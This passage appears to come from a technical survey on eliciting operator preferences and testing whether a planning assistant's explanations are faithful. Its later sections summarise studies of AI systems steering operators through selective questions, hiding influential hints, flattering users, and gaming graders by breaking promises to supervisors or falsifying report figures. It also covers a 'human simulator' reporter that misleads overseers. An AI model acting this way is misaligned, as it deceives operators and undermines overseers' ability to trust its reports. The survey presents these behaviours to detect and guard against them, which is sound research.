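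These calculations assume the operator answers correctly. If one answer in ten is wrong, the value of the question about speed and safety falls from 0.33 to 0.23. The operator's attention is also limited. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) considers several tasks that share one person, where a question about one task uses attention the others may need.

Sometimes it is better to act first and let the operator object. Suppose we deduct 0.1 points for the effort of answering a question or making a correction. Asking then gains a net 0.23 points. Recommending A at once and letting the operator switch to B gains about 0.34, because only the 37.5% who are better off with B have to make a correction. This works only if those operators notice that B is better before the van leaves.

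*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that makes this comparison. When users could correct its answers, it asked fewer questions and needed fewer clarifications overall, including corrections. In a simulated kitchen where users had hidden preferences, such as for non-dairy milk, it satisfied 56 to 59% of those preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask questions, and asked about a fifth as many questions. All the users in these tests were simulated.

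### When to branch and when to hedge

A branched explanation gives the operator the question and the answers together, so they can apply it without telling the system anything. The obvious version is "if speed matters to you at least as much as safety, A; otherwise, B." Its second half is wrong for a quarter of the operators it addresses. A version that is true for everyone needs a third branch:

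- If speed matters to you at least as much as safety, A is at least as good as B.
- If safety matters to you at least as much as speed and economy together, B is at least as good as A.
- Otherwise, either plan could be better, but the difference is at most one point.

If all weightings are equally likely, the first branch covers half of them and the other two cover a quarter each. Any safety minimum needs its own branch before these three.

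Branches suit a written report with several readers, an operator who isn't available for questions, or one who would rather not reveal their priorities. They work badly when there are many options, since the number of conditions grows, and when operators can't tell which condition describes them. (The conditional explanations described earlier branch in the same way on what the operator believes.)

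Hedging makes sense when little is at stake, or when another question would be more trouble than it is worth. If the operator has answered "no" to the question about speed and safety, the system could say, "I recommend B. If safety matters only a little more to you than speed, A may be better, but by at most one point." A hedge is much less useful before the system has asked any questions, because A could still be up to 3 points worse. When an operator might lose that much, the system should ask a question or offer a branch instead.

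### Questions that lower the worst-case regret

The value of information depends on the probabilities that the system assigns to the weightings. Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues (2006), in *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion*, avoid this by looking at the worst case. For an option x, the worst-case regret, which they call maximum regret, is

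MR(x) = the largest value of u(x′) − u(x), over all objectives u in the set and all available options x′

The system recommends the option whose maximum regret is smallest, and asks questions to make that number smaller. In the van example, the question about speed and safety has this effect:

| | Maximum regret of A | Maximum regret of B | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before asking | 3 | 3 | either |
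| After "yes" | 0 | 3 | A |
| After "no" | 3 | 1 | B |

Whatever the answer, the operator can lose at most one point. Asking is better here both on average and in the worst case. But the best question on average isn't always the best in the worst case, as two other questions show.

| Question | Average value | Worst-case regret that may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Does speed matter at least as much as safety? | 0.33 | 1 |
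| Does economy matter at least as much as safety? | 0.17 | 3 |
| Does safety make up at least 80% of what matters to you? | 0.09 | 2.2 |

If the system couldn't ask about speed and safety, the question about economy would be better on average, and the one about 80% would be better in the worst case. Only 4% of weightings lead to a "yes" on the 80% question, so it rarely changes the recommendation. But a "yes" identifies the operators who would lose most with A, and after a "no", nobody can lose more than 2.2 points with A. The question about economy is useful more often, but after a "no", the operator may still care only about speed or only about safety, so the worst case is as bad as before.

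A system that only asks questions guaranteed to reduce regret can therefore get stuck. In *Incremental Utility Elicitation with the Minimax Regret Decision Criterion*, Wang and Boutilier simulated a bidder in three auctions with 27 possible combinations of bids. Each question asked whether the bidder would prefer a certain outcome or a gamble between the best and worst outcomes. One method always chose the question with the largest guaranteed reduction in regret. In every run, it stalled after at most five questions because each remaining question had a possible answer that would not have reduced regret. The worst-case regret still averaged 0.8, with outcomes valued from 0 to 1.

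Another method weighted the reduction after each answer by that answer's probability. Its average worst-case regret fell below 0.1 within 20 questions, and the actual loss fell below 0.1 after five. Wang and Boutilier prove that this method never stalls while any regret remains. It uses probabilities only to choose questions and still bases its recommendation on the worst case. If the probabilities are wrong, the system may ask more questions than necessary, but its guarantee still holds. The method therefore suits a system that has only a rough idea of what its operators want.

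*Expected regret* is a compromise between the two criteria. For each rival option, *Bayesian preference elicitation for multiobjective combinatorial optimization* (2020) averages the loss from choosing the recommended option instead over the possible weights, counting the loss as zero where the recommended option is better. The expected regret is the largest of these averages. If the weightings are equally likely, A has an expected regret of 0.375 and B of about 0.71, so this rule favours A before the operator is asked any questions.

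The system can also use regret to decide which questions to skip. *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities* (2012) describes the *current solution* strategy, in which the system asks only about the values that separate its current recommendation from the alternative that could beat it by the most. In an experiment on sequential decisions, *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) used this strategy to find a near-optimal policy after fewer than 50 questions, which was less than one per unknown reward value. Much of the uncertainty about the person's rewards remained, but it hardly affected the choice of policy. Proving that the policy was near-optimal took further questions.

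However, the guarantee covers only the options available at the time. In the van example, A has no regret after a "yes". If a new plan scoring 10, 1 and 6 appears the next day, A's maximum regret rises to 2, because an operator who cares only about speed would prefer the new plan. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) therefore tries to learn each person's weights, which can be reused when the options change.

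Boutilier and colleagues acknowledge that many decision theorists find minimax regret too cautious, and that an irrelevant option can change its recommendation. For example, plans A and B each start with a maximum regret of 3. Adding a plan that scores 10 on safety and 0 on everything else raises A's maximum regret to 6 and leaves B's at 3. The rule now picks B, although neither plan has changed and the new one has a maximum regret of 8. They defend the criterion by arguing that reliable probabilities over people's preferences are hard to get, and that a good average is little comfort to someone who receives a bad recommendation. They mention procurement clients who wanted a guaranteed limit on the savings they might miss. The worst case seems the better guide when a wrong choice could seriously harm a few operators, and the average when choices are frequent and mistakes do little harm.

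### Learning from the operator's counter-proposal

Operators sometimes reveal their preferences by suggesting a different plan. Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues, in *RADAR-X*, describe a planning assistant for a fire chief in Tempe, Arizona. In their example, the chief wants to deploy both small and big fire engines, post on social media and address the press. In the system's model, deploying the small engines rules out the big ones, and posting on social media rules out addressing the press. RADAR-X first looks for a minimal set of corrections that shows why the proposal can't work. It then treats the proposal as evidence of what the chief wants, and can use it in three ways:

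- The closest-plan method keeps as much of the proposal as possible. In the example, it keeps the small engines and the press address.
- The conflict-set method shows the chief each group of actions that can't go together, and the chief chooses what to drop.
- The plausible-set method lists the largest combinations that do work, and the chief picks one.

The closest-plan method needs no further input, but it is still a single guess, since the chief may care most about the two actions it dropped. With the other methods, the chief chooses between concrete actions, which is probably easier than comparing abstract weights. When there are many conflicts, conflict sets should be easier to read than a list of the largest workable combinations. Ten separate pairs of conflicting actions require ten small choices but produce 1,024 such combinations.

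Computing either kind of set took eight or nine seconds for a proposal with one conflict and about 30 seconds for the example with two. Valmeekam and colleagues timed these methods but did not try them on users, and their study with 35 students tested only the explanations. Of the 32 students who asked for an explanation, 12 wanted to know why the system had not chosen their own plan, and 20 why it had chosen its plan over all others. The system's plan depended on two facts that the students didn't know. Of those who received the facts one at a time, 83% accepted the plan, compared with 42% of those who received both at once. The groups were small and the students chose their own question, so the difference may reflect which students asked which question. Students could also have accepted the plan without understanding it.

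### Explaining while the operator's type is hidden

*Not all users are the same* (Soni, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2021) describes how to plan a series of explanations for a user whose type is unknown. In its main example, a supervisor watches a rescue robot and marks each step as expected or unexpected. The supervisor may be one of five types, each with two mistaken beliefs. One type, for instance, thinks refuelling is unnecessary and puddles can break the robot.

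The system first learns the types from earlier observers. For each observer, it estimates the smallest set of messages that would make all the robot's steps understandable, and it groups observers who need similar messages. It adds groups until another split would reduce the disagreement within them only slightly.

With a new user, the system starts with a probability for each type and updates it after every reaction:

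new probability of type t ∝ old probability of t × P(the user's labels | messages so far, t)

It then chooses messages to keep down a total penalty, which combines a penalty for giving messages with one for steps that the user still finds unexpected. This problem is a *partially observable Markov decision process*, a standard model for acting when part of the situation is hidden. The system can therefore learn about the user by withholding an explanation. If one type of user understands a step without help and another doesn't, the system can tell which type it has from the user's reaction.

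In simulations of the rescue task, a planner that knew the user's type had an average penalty of 1.73 for messages and unexpected steps, weighted equally. The best methods that had to work out the type averaged 0.93 more, and a system that treated everyone as the same type averaged 12.06 more. A method that never planned ahead to gather information did as well as one that looked two steps ahead. Soni and colleagues had expected this, because the system can infer from an unexpected label that it has assumed the wrong type.

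They also tested the method on 40 people, half of whom received personalized explanations and half conformant ones.

| | Conformant | Personalized | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time taken | 120 seconds | 101 seconds | 0.04 |
| Steps still unexpected at the end | 1.45 | 0.65 | 0.032 |
| Quiz score out of 4 | 2.60 | 3.45 | 0.024 |

The conformant explanations should have left no step unexpected, so participants presumably overlooked or forgot part of the longer explanation, which is a drawback of trying to suit everyone at once. However, the test favoured personalization in one respect, because the experimenters assigned each participant one of the five types and taught them its beliefs, so every participant fit a type.

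Operators of these types differ only in how they understand the task, so they should all eventually accept the same plan. Extending the method to cover differences in goals would require including the operator's weights in the hidden type. The system would also have to be able to change its recommendation as well as its messages.

### When the conversation changes the preferences

The discussion so far has assumed that the operator's weights are unknown but fixed. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue that people partly form their preferences during the interaction. They cite experiments in which people were more likely to favour a medical treatment when it was described by its survival rate rather than its mortality rate. People also express different preferences depending on whether they choose between options, rate them or put a price on them, and survey answers change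 with the wording and order of the questions. Choosing an option can also raise someone's opinion of it, most often when their initial preference was weak or uncertain.

Ouerdane likewise assumes that there is no true preference to discover, and concludes that a system must stay open to correction. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) similarly found that when a system helped people describe the feed they wanted, they often worked out what they wanted by adopting, editing or reacting against its suggestions.

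If an operator has never compared speed with safety, a "yes" may not reveal a weighting that existed before the question, and different wording might have produced a "no". This makes the calculation of what a question is worth less reliable. The system could ask about the same trade-off from the other side, for instance whether the operator would give up 3 points of speed for 3 points of safety. If the two answers conflict, it should treat the weights as undecided and show the operator both branches.

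Changing someone's preferences isn't always harmful. An operator who starts to care about safety after seeing that A scores only 4 has learned something. Kanwal and Tran point out that schools and public health programmes shape preferences on purpose, and that no system that structures an interaction is neutral. They would judge this influence by its results, including whether people endorse their new preferences on reflection and whether they formed them from accurate information.

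A system can steer an operator without saying anything false, either by leaving out facts, as in the earlier examples, or by choosing which questions to ask. Suppose the van company earns more from plan A, and the system asks only whether safety makes up at least 80% of what matters to the operator. If all weightings are equally likely, 96% of them lead to a "no", after which A is the better recommendation on average. The system can honestly recommend A to all of these operators, although about 35% of them would be better off with B. If it had asked about speed and safety instead, it would have recommended A to only half of the operators, and A would have been right for all of them. The 80% question may also make operators think they care little about safety, which could make the recommendation seem to suit them better than it does.

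### Safeguards against steering

One safeguard is to fix the questions in advance, so that the system can't adapt them to push a particular operator towards A. *Robust Active Preference Elicitation* (2020) studies how to choose questions either offline, before any answers come in, or one at a time. It shows that finding the offline questions that minimize worst-case regret is generally NP-hard when the options are discrete. A fixed list also wastes questions, since an operator who says that speed matters at least as much as safety doesn't need a second question. A person with no stake in the outcome should check the list for bias, because the 80% question would steer operators just as well if it were written in advance.

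Another safeguard is to show the strongest case for each option. The case for A is its lead in speed and economy, together with the first of the three branches above, and the case for B is its lead in safety, together with the second branch. Plan C doesn't need a case, because A is at least as good as C for everyone. The system should also state the coverage of each recommendation, because giving both cases equal space could make the choice look closer than it is if nearly all plausible weightings favoured one option.

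The studies above support these safeguards only indirectly. The experiments that Kanwal and Tran cite show that wording and order matter, which is a reason to stop a system from varying them freely. But fixing a question's wording only makes its influence the same for every operator and does not remove it. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* recommends presenting suggestions as provisional and letting people compare alternatives and revise earlier answers. That advice is based on observing how participants used the system, which is weaker evidence than comparing versions with and without these features. Sukkerd and colleagues fixed each participant's priorities in advance, so their study could not show whether explanations change those priorities. A more direct test would give undecided operators the same true facts in different orders, with and without the strongest case for each plan, and measure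 how much their choices vary.

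## Checking that the explanation reports the system and does not just suit the listener

Fixed questions and a fair case for each option protect the operator only if the facts in the explanation are the ones the system uses. The proof that A is at least as good as C under every weighting assumes the scores are correct. Suppose the system predicts a safety score of 2 for plan A, but the explanation gives 4. Every step of the proof is still valid. But with the system's score of 2, A minus C is 4w1 − 2w2 + w3, which is negative for operators who put enough weight on safety. If all weightings are equally likely, the claim's coverage is about 78%, not 100%.

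Coverage does not account for such errors. They are rare and easy to find when a program copies figures from a table into a sentence. They are more of a concern when a learned model writes the explanation, because its training may have rewarded text that reads well to someone who cannot see the figures.

### Where the outcome claims come from

A planner with an explicit model keeps its predictions in a form that people can read. If the explanation says the van will arrive at 9.40, anyone can check this by adding up the travel times the planner used. The explanation is faithful if the planner did use those times, even if they are out of date.

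Reading an explanation off a simple model works only if that model made the choice. Researchers sometimes train a decision tree to imitate a neural network that nobody can read. Gajcin and Dusparic (2022), in *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, describe a tree that could not match the performance of the network it imitated. Deeper trees did better on a video-game task but were harder to follow. An explanation taken from such a tree is only roughly faithful to the network, even though it describes the tree accurately.

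Many agents trained by trial and error learn a *Q-value* for each action in each situation. This is the total reward the agent expects from then on if it takes that action, and the agent chooses the action with the highest Q-value. *What Did You Think Would Happen?* (Yau, Russell and Hadfield, 2020) proves that Q-values alone are not always enough to tell which events the agent expects. For example, if two routes from the depot each end in a reward of 2, the depot has a value of 2 whichever route the agent expects to take.

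Their remedy is to record the expected events during training. Next to each Q-value, the agent keeps a *belief map* H(s, a), which lists how often it expects to meet each later situation and action after taking action a in situation s. Whenever the agent updates the Q-value, it updates the map in the same way:

H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + α · [1(s, a) + γ·H(s′, a′) − H(s, a)]

Here s′ is the next situation, a′ is the action with the highest Q-value there, α is the learning rate, γ is the discount on later events, and 1(s, a) counts the present visit. If the map and the Q-values both start at zero, the Q-value at every stage of training exactly equals the sum of the expected visits, each multiplied by its reward.

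The belief map shows what the agent expects, even when the agent is wrong. In one of the paper's examples, a blackjack player trained on a small, fixed set of past hands stopped drawing cards too early. Its map showed that it overestimated the chance of going bust. Simulating the game forward would not have revealed this, because a simulation shows what is likely to happen, not what the agent had learned to expect. A system that can produce both a map and a simulation should compare them, since a large difference suggests that the agent chose its action because of a mistaken expectation.

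The guarantee covers only agents that keep a separate entry for each situation. Neural networks start from random values, so the match is only approximate for them, and Yau and colleagues warn that the method could then attribute the wrong intention to an agent. Checking that the totals agree is also a weak test by itself, because in the example with two routes, a map that showed the wrong route would also give a total of 2.

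A language model can describe outcomes without any such record. It produces its account as it does any other text, and the account need not match whatever determined its answer. If a planner supplied the figures and the language model only put them into words, a program can check the account against the figures. If the language model produced the figures itself, testers have to rely on its behaviour.

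### Was that really the reason?

A faithful explanation has to describe outcomes accurately and name the ones that led to the choice. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) defines intention in a way that can also be used as a test. An agent intended an outcome of its action if guaranteeing the same outcome from another action would make that other action just as good for the agent. Suppose a robot surgeon operates to save a patient, who dies during the operation. The robot did not intend the death, because guaranteeing that the patient would also die without surgery would not make withholding surgery any better.

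In the earlier case, a system ranks the van's plans on economy alone but gives speed as its reason for choosing A. A tester can raise B's speed from 5 to 8, the same as A's, and run the system again. The system still chooses A, so speed was not the reason. If the tester instead raises B's economy from 5 to 6, the system ranks the two plans equally. These tests take two extra runs with a planner, but they are harder with a language model because any change in the wording may affect the answer for reasons unrelated to speed or economy.

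### Varying only the objective

A tester can check whether an explanation just suits the listener by changing only the listener. Facts about a plan do not depend on who is asking, so if the explanations give conflicting facts, at least one of them is wrong.

1. Fix the situation, the options and the action to explain, and save the system's own predictions.
2. Write several descriptions of the operator that differ only in the objective, and one that mentions no objective.
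3. Ask what the action will lead to, and collect many explanations for each description, since a language model may answer differently each time.
4. Have someone who hasn't seen the descriptions turn each explanation into a list of factual claims, with the outcome, the figure and the period it covers.
5. Compare the lists with one another and with the saved predictions. Count contradictions and omissions separately.

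An explanation may emphasize different facts for different listeners, but it must not change the facts. For example, a system might predict that plan A will save 20 minutes a day and use less fuel than plan B, but that the risk of a collision over a month of deliveries is 4% with A and 1% with B.

| Operator's objective | Explanation of plan A | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None given | "Saves 20 minutes a day. Collision risk 4% a month." | Matches the predictions |
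| Safety | "Collision risk 4% a month. Saves 20 minutes a day." | Different order, allowed |
| Economy | "Uses less fuel and saves 20 minutes a day." | Omits the risk |
| Speed | "Saves 20 minutes a day, with negligible risk." | Contradicts the predictions |

The last explanation contradicts the first two but not the third, which leaves out the risk, so two of the six possible pairs conflict. Before the test, someone has to decide which probabilities "negligible" covers, preferably by asking operators how they understand the word. If they take it to mean less than one in a thousand, the explanation understates the risk by a factor of at least 40.

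If the system calls the extra collision risk "negligible" because an operator in a hurry cares less about collisions, it is judging the operator's priorities, not predicting an outcome, and it doesn't know enough about the operator to do that. Suppose option A saves this operator time worth £300 a month, and a collision would cost £12,000. The extra risk of 3 percentage points costs £360 a month on average, so even this operator should choose B. An operator who believes the risk is negligible would choose A and lose an average of £60 a month.

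A single bad explanation could be an accident, so the test needs a comparison group. If "negligible" appears in 15 of 50 explanations for operators in a hurry, and in 2 of 50 when the description gives no objective, mentioning the hurry raises the error rate by 26 percentage points. Even if 50 explanations contain no contradictions, the true rate could still be almost 6% (at the usual 95% confidence level).

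*Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) recounts a precedent for this idea from 2019, in which models gave directly contradictory explanations after an inconsequential change to the prompt. A model that called the risk negligible for everyone would never contradict itself, so the last step also uses the saved predictions. Counting contradictions also doesn't detect whether a model steers the listener by choosing which true statements to include.

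### What language models leave out

Much of the recent evidence on whether language models report what drove their answers comes from quizzes with planted hints. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested 12 open-weight models that write out their reasoning before answering. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions once without a hint and once with each of six hints that pointed to a wrong answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, Young checked whether its reasoning acknowledged the hint.

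Another language model judged the 10,276 switches caused by the five hints that added text. It found an acknowledgement in 69.7% of them, with rates for individual models from 39.7% to 89.9%. The rate was 79.4% when the hint was an answer key obtained without permission. It was lowest, at 35.5%, when the prompt claimed that the model had given the same answer in an earlier conversation. Larger models did not have reliably higher rates than smaller ones.

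One hint tested for *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with people at the expense of accuracy, by adding to the prompt that a Stanford professor believed a certain wrong answer. The models switched to that answer in 2,034 of 5,976 runs (34%), and the judge found an acknowledgement in 53.9% of those. This is only indirect evidence about explanations for operators, because the opinion was an expert's rather than the user's, and the models were answering quiz questions rather than estimating risks. Young also cites a study by Sharma and colleagues in which five leading assistants consistently shifted towards answers that users suggested.

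The percentages depend heavily on how acknowledgements are counted. A second method accepted any reasoning that contained certain phrases about the hint, and used a panel of three language models to judge the remaining cases. With this method, the acknowledgement rate for the professor's opinion was 97.3% instead of 53.9%. The tested models apparently mentioned the professor nearly every time, but the stricter judge often did not find that their reasoning depended on the professor's view.

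Operators often see a model's final answer but not its reasoning. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) examined 10,506 cases where a model had followed a hint, searching the reasoning and the answer for words related to the hint. The words appeared only in the reasoning in 55.4% of cases, in both places in 32.4%, and in neither in 11.8%. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, never mentioned a hint in its answers, although it did in its reasoning 93% of the time. Qwen3.5-27B left the hint out of its answer in only about a fifth of cases.

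These omissions may not be concealment. The models were instructed to select one answer and were not asked what had influenced them. The search also counted words such as "source" and "evaluation", which can appear for other reasons. Young hypothesizes that the pattern is a by-product of training, not deliberate deception. Whatever the cause, anyone who checks explanations should also read the system's reasoning if it is available.

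*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects to this kind of test, arguing that written reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. A dispatcher might look at a route because a colleague suggested it, then choose it because it is shorter. An explanation that mentions only the distance would be incomplete but not wrong. This seems a fair objection to treating every omission as a failure, but it is less convincing when the hint points to a wrong answer that the model would not otherwise have given.

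### What self-explanations get right

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* points out another weakness of planted hints, which is that they stop working as a test once models no longer fall for them. Its own test, based on prediction, uses a second language model as the observer. The observer sees a question and the first model's answer, then predicts the first model's answer to a similar question. It does this with and without the explanation, and the score is

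(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, the explanation has removed 9 of the 30 percentage points of error, for a score of 30%.

Most of the questions came from real records on subjects such as heart disease, income and staff turnover, and the two questions in a pair differed in at most two features. Over 7,000 pairs, the explanations of 18 models scored between 11% and 37%. For comparison, the researchers substituted explanations from other models that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations scored 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points higher on average, depending on the model family. This small advantage suggests that models have some access to what drives their answers.

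The averages include the 5% to 15% of explanations that led every observer to the wrong prediction. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women switched places, it chose to swerve. Scores were lower on moral dilemmas (6%) than on diabetes diagnoses (43%). Trade-offs between speed and safety may be more like the dilemmas, and if so, the overall average overstates how well explanations of them would score.

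People may benefit less from explanations than programs do. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 people to predict how GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions. Explanations raised participants' average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. Some participants abandoned a correct prediction because of a plausible detail that was irrelevant to the model's next answer.

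The favourable results and the hint experiments are compatible, because an explanation can reveal a good deal about a model on average and still leave out the influence that mattered in a particular case. It is reasonable to use a language model's account as evidence about why it chose an action. But a figure such as a 4% collision risk should come from a planner's model or a stored prediction, where someone can look it up.

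### Explanations that please a grader

Developers train language models partly with *graders*, which are programs or people that score the models' output. A model may learn to pursue a high score instead of what its developers want. As long as the grader rewards the right behaviour, both aims produce the same output, so good behaviour doesn't show which aim the model has learned.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, separate the two by changing what a model has learned about its grader. They train one copy of the model on invented memos, articles and other documents in which the grader rewards a certain feature and the developer prefers its opposite. They train a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. The measure is

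gap = rate of the feature in the first copy − rate of the feature in the second copy

A positive gap means the model favors what the grader rewards over what someone else wants. The documents have to describe a conflict between the two, because a model that learned only what the grader rewards might infer that users want the same thing.

The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), applies this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a run with no safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to finish the job. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

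| | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late version | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In another task, closer to explanation, the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified figures in a regulatory report. The gap was again small for the early version and large for the late one. Training that rewarded cheating on software tests also made models follow the grader more. On a question of coding style, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for GPT-OSS-120B and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5.

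None of these experiments involved explaining a plan to an operator, but they give a reason to expect trouble there. If people who rate explanations prefer reassuring ones, a model that follows its grader will tend to write "negligible" where its own estimate is 4%. Such a model might also pass the vary-the-objective test by recognizing that it is a test. When Højmark and colleagues used a prompt that described a conflict between a grader and a user, GPT-5.5 treated it as a test and sided with the user.

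A stricter version of the vary-the-objective test could use their design, training one copy of the model on documents saying that graders reward exact risk figures and another on documents saying that graders reward reassurance. If the two copies reported different risks for the same plan, the figures would depend on what the model expects to be rewarded for.

The evidence comes from one training run of one model family, mostly on short programming tasks, and released models normally also go through safety training. On two of the four main coding tests, the increase over training was smaller and less consistent. Højmark and colleagues also had to adjust their documents extensively to get reliable results, so finding no gap in a new model could mean the method failed. Their results are a good reason to check whether explanations have this problem, but they don't show how common it is.

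### When nobody can check the answer

Some claims are about things that neither the operator nor the tester can observe. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, ask how to get a system to report what it has worked out in such cases. In their example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault. It predicts what a camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and carries out a sequence whose predicted video looks good to people. Some sequences are too complicated for people to follow, and one of them might let a thief swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera while the video still looks perfect. To predict that video, the AI must represent the swap or the tampering in some form.

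One solution is to add a *reporter*, a part of the system that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People can train it on cases simple enough that they are sure of the answer. But at least two kinds of reporter would give the right answers in training. A *direct translator* converts the system's picture of the situation into human terms. A *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from the video. Their answers differ only when the tampering is too clever for a person to notice, and the human simulator then reports that the diamond is safe.

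The human simulator is an extreme case of an explanation that suits the listener, since it always reports what the listener would have concluded. Varying the operator's objective would not expose it, because hurried and cautious operators would get the same false answer. Training may even favour the simulator. If people mislabel 10 of 1,000 training cases, the direct translator is marked wrong on those 10, while a human simulator that copies the mistakes is marked wrong on none.

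Christiano and colleagues consider several remedies:

- **More cameras and sensors.** These make tampering harder, but a capable enough system might find a plan that fools all of them. People would also have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from their own AI.
- **Better training data.** People could label harder cases, for example with more time or with help from other AI systems. A reporter that simulates these better-informed people would still match every label, and would fail on any plan that could fool them too.
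- **Regularization.** This means adding a penalty to training that makes the human simulator less attractive, such as a penalty for complexity. It works only if honest translation is the simpler method, which may not be true if the system's picture of the world is very different from a person's.
- **Avoiding plans that people can't follow.** This removes the problem, but if such plans work much better, someone will have a strong incentive to use them.

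They conclude that none of the changes they examine to the data or the penalties solves the problem. But their standard is demanding, since a proposal fails if they can describe one plausible situation, however unlikely, in which it could produce a dishonest reporter. They also find it plausible at first sight that simple training would produce an honest reporter, because the predictor has already worked out what is happening and translating that may be the most natural way to answer.

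The belief maps for blackjack avoid the difficulty because their entries are hands of cards, which people already have names for. A neural network that plans van routes may have no entry for "collision", only patterns of numbers that someone has to interpret. The company would find out about most collisions and could compare them with the predictions, but it may never find out about slow damage to a bridge on the route, so a report of "no damage" could go uncorrected for years. A system should mark such claims as unverified, and an operator may reasonably accept a slower route if someone can check its outcomes.

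## Testing the explanation on simulated and real operators

An explanation can match everything the system predicts and still give some operators the wrong advice. For example, if a system assumes equal weights, its report that A is at least as good as B may match its own calculation, but the claim is false for 37.5% of weightings. A computer can find many such failures before anyone reads the explanation.

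### Searching for a counterexample

A counterexample is an objective in the set under which the explanation is wrong. For a comparison claim under the weighted sum, the linear program that tests for a necessary preference finds a counterexample if one exists. For "A is at least as good as B", the program minimizes 3w1 − 3w2 + w3 and returns the weights (0, 1, 0). An operator with these weights scores A 3 points lower than B, so the claim does not hold for every operator.

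If a developer objects that nobody cares only about safety, the tester can require every attribute to have at least 10% of the weight and search again. The program then returns the weights (0.1, 0.8, 0.1), under which A still trails by 2 points.

The search should cover every statement in the explanation. The earlier two-branch version said "if speed matters to you at least as much as safety, A; otherwise, B". The search would show that the second half is wrong by finding operators who care almost only about economy, for whom A leads by almost one point.

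Hard limits need separate checks, since a search over weights can't find them. Checking the limits one at a time is enough, because a plan that satisfies each limit satisfies any combination of them.

A statement with no counterexample can still mislead by omission, as "A is faster and more economical than B" does. To catch this, the tester can simulate a reader who assumes unmentioned scores are equal, then search for the objective under which that reader loses most.

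### Testing a sample of objectives

Exact search is often impossible, for instance when a simulator calculates the value of each plan or a language model words each explanation differently. The tester can then draw objectives at random and check the explanation against each one. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 independent draws is

(1 − p)^300

If an explanation fails for 1% of simulated operators, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 random draws is about 4.9%. A tester who sees none can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. With n draws and no failures, the upper bound on the rate is roughly 3/n, so showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 draws. A single failure in 300 draws raises the bound to about 1.6%. If the developer rewrites the explanation after a failure, the tester needs new draws, because an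 explanation revised to pass the old ones may fail on others.

Sampling can miss a small group of operators. For example, an explanation might be wrong only for operators who give safety at least 95% of the weight. If all weightings are equally likely, these operators make up 0.25% of the total, and 300 random draws will include none of them 47% of the time. Where a linear program applies, it would find them directly.

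The bound also holds only for the distribution the tester sampled. The table shows the coverage of "A is at least as good as B" under four distributions. In the last three, a weighting's probability is proportional to the weight it gives one attribute, which raises that attribute's average weight from a third to a half.

| Distribution of operators | Coverage |
|---|---|
| All weightings equally likely | 62.5% |
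| Tilted towards speed | 81.3% |
| Tilted towards economy | 71.9% |
| Tilted towards safety | 34.4% |

The claim "A is at least as good as C" has 100% coverage in every row of the table. For claims that do have counterexamples, a coverage figure means little unless the tester also states the distribution. The tilts in the table make some weightings up to three times as likely as they are under equal probabilities, so a failure rate of 1% could become 3%. A tester who doesn't know the operators should report coverage under several distributions, including one that favours the operators most likely to be misled.

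### Language models as stand-ins for operators

These calculations assume that operators understand the explanation and apply their weights correctly. Language models offer a cheap first check of how people might react to the wording. In *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026) ran adapted versions of five published studies of explanations on 14 models. The average correlation between the models' rankings of the explanation types and those of the original participants was 0.65, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship.

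Kenny and colleagues focus on rankings because a model can misjudge how much an explanation helps and still identify the better of two explanations. They compare this to two badly calibrated thermometers that can still show which of two rooms is warmer. The ranking is correct as long as the model's errors for the two explanations differ by less than the true difference in how much the explanations help. In one study, where the human results were close together, two Claude models had a correlation of −0.5. In a text-classification task, the models were so accurate without help that explanations could improve their answers only a little.

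Other comparisons also suggest caution about the size of simulated effects. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) describes two sets of studies in which simulated effects correlated with human effects at roughly 0.85 and 0.5, but the models overestimated the human effects in both. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) compared simulated users with people from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, and describes the simulations as unreliable proxies.

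Kenny and colleagues point out that asking one model the same question many times doesn't reproduce the differences between people. To simulate operators with different objectives, a tester has to write those objectives into the prompts. Even then, the results are best used to discard weak explanations before a study with people, which is roughly what Kenny and colleagues recommend.

### Three values of an explanation

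A study with people needs a standard for how much an explanation could have helped. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, a paper they revised in 2026, provide one. They start from a decision task, which consists of the possible facts, their probabilities, the available actions and a payoff for each combination of action and fact. They then define three values:

theoretic value = R(inputs) − R(nothing)

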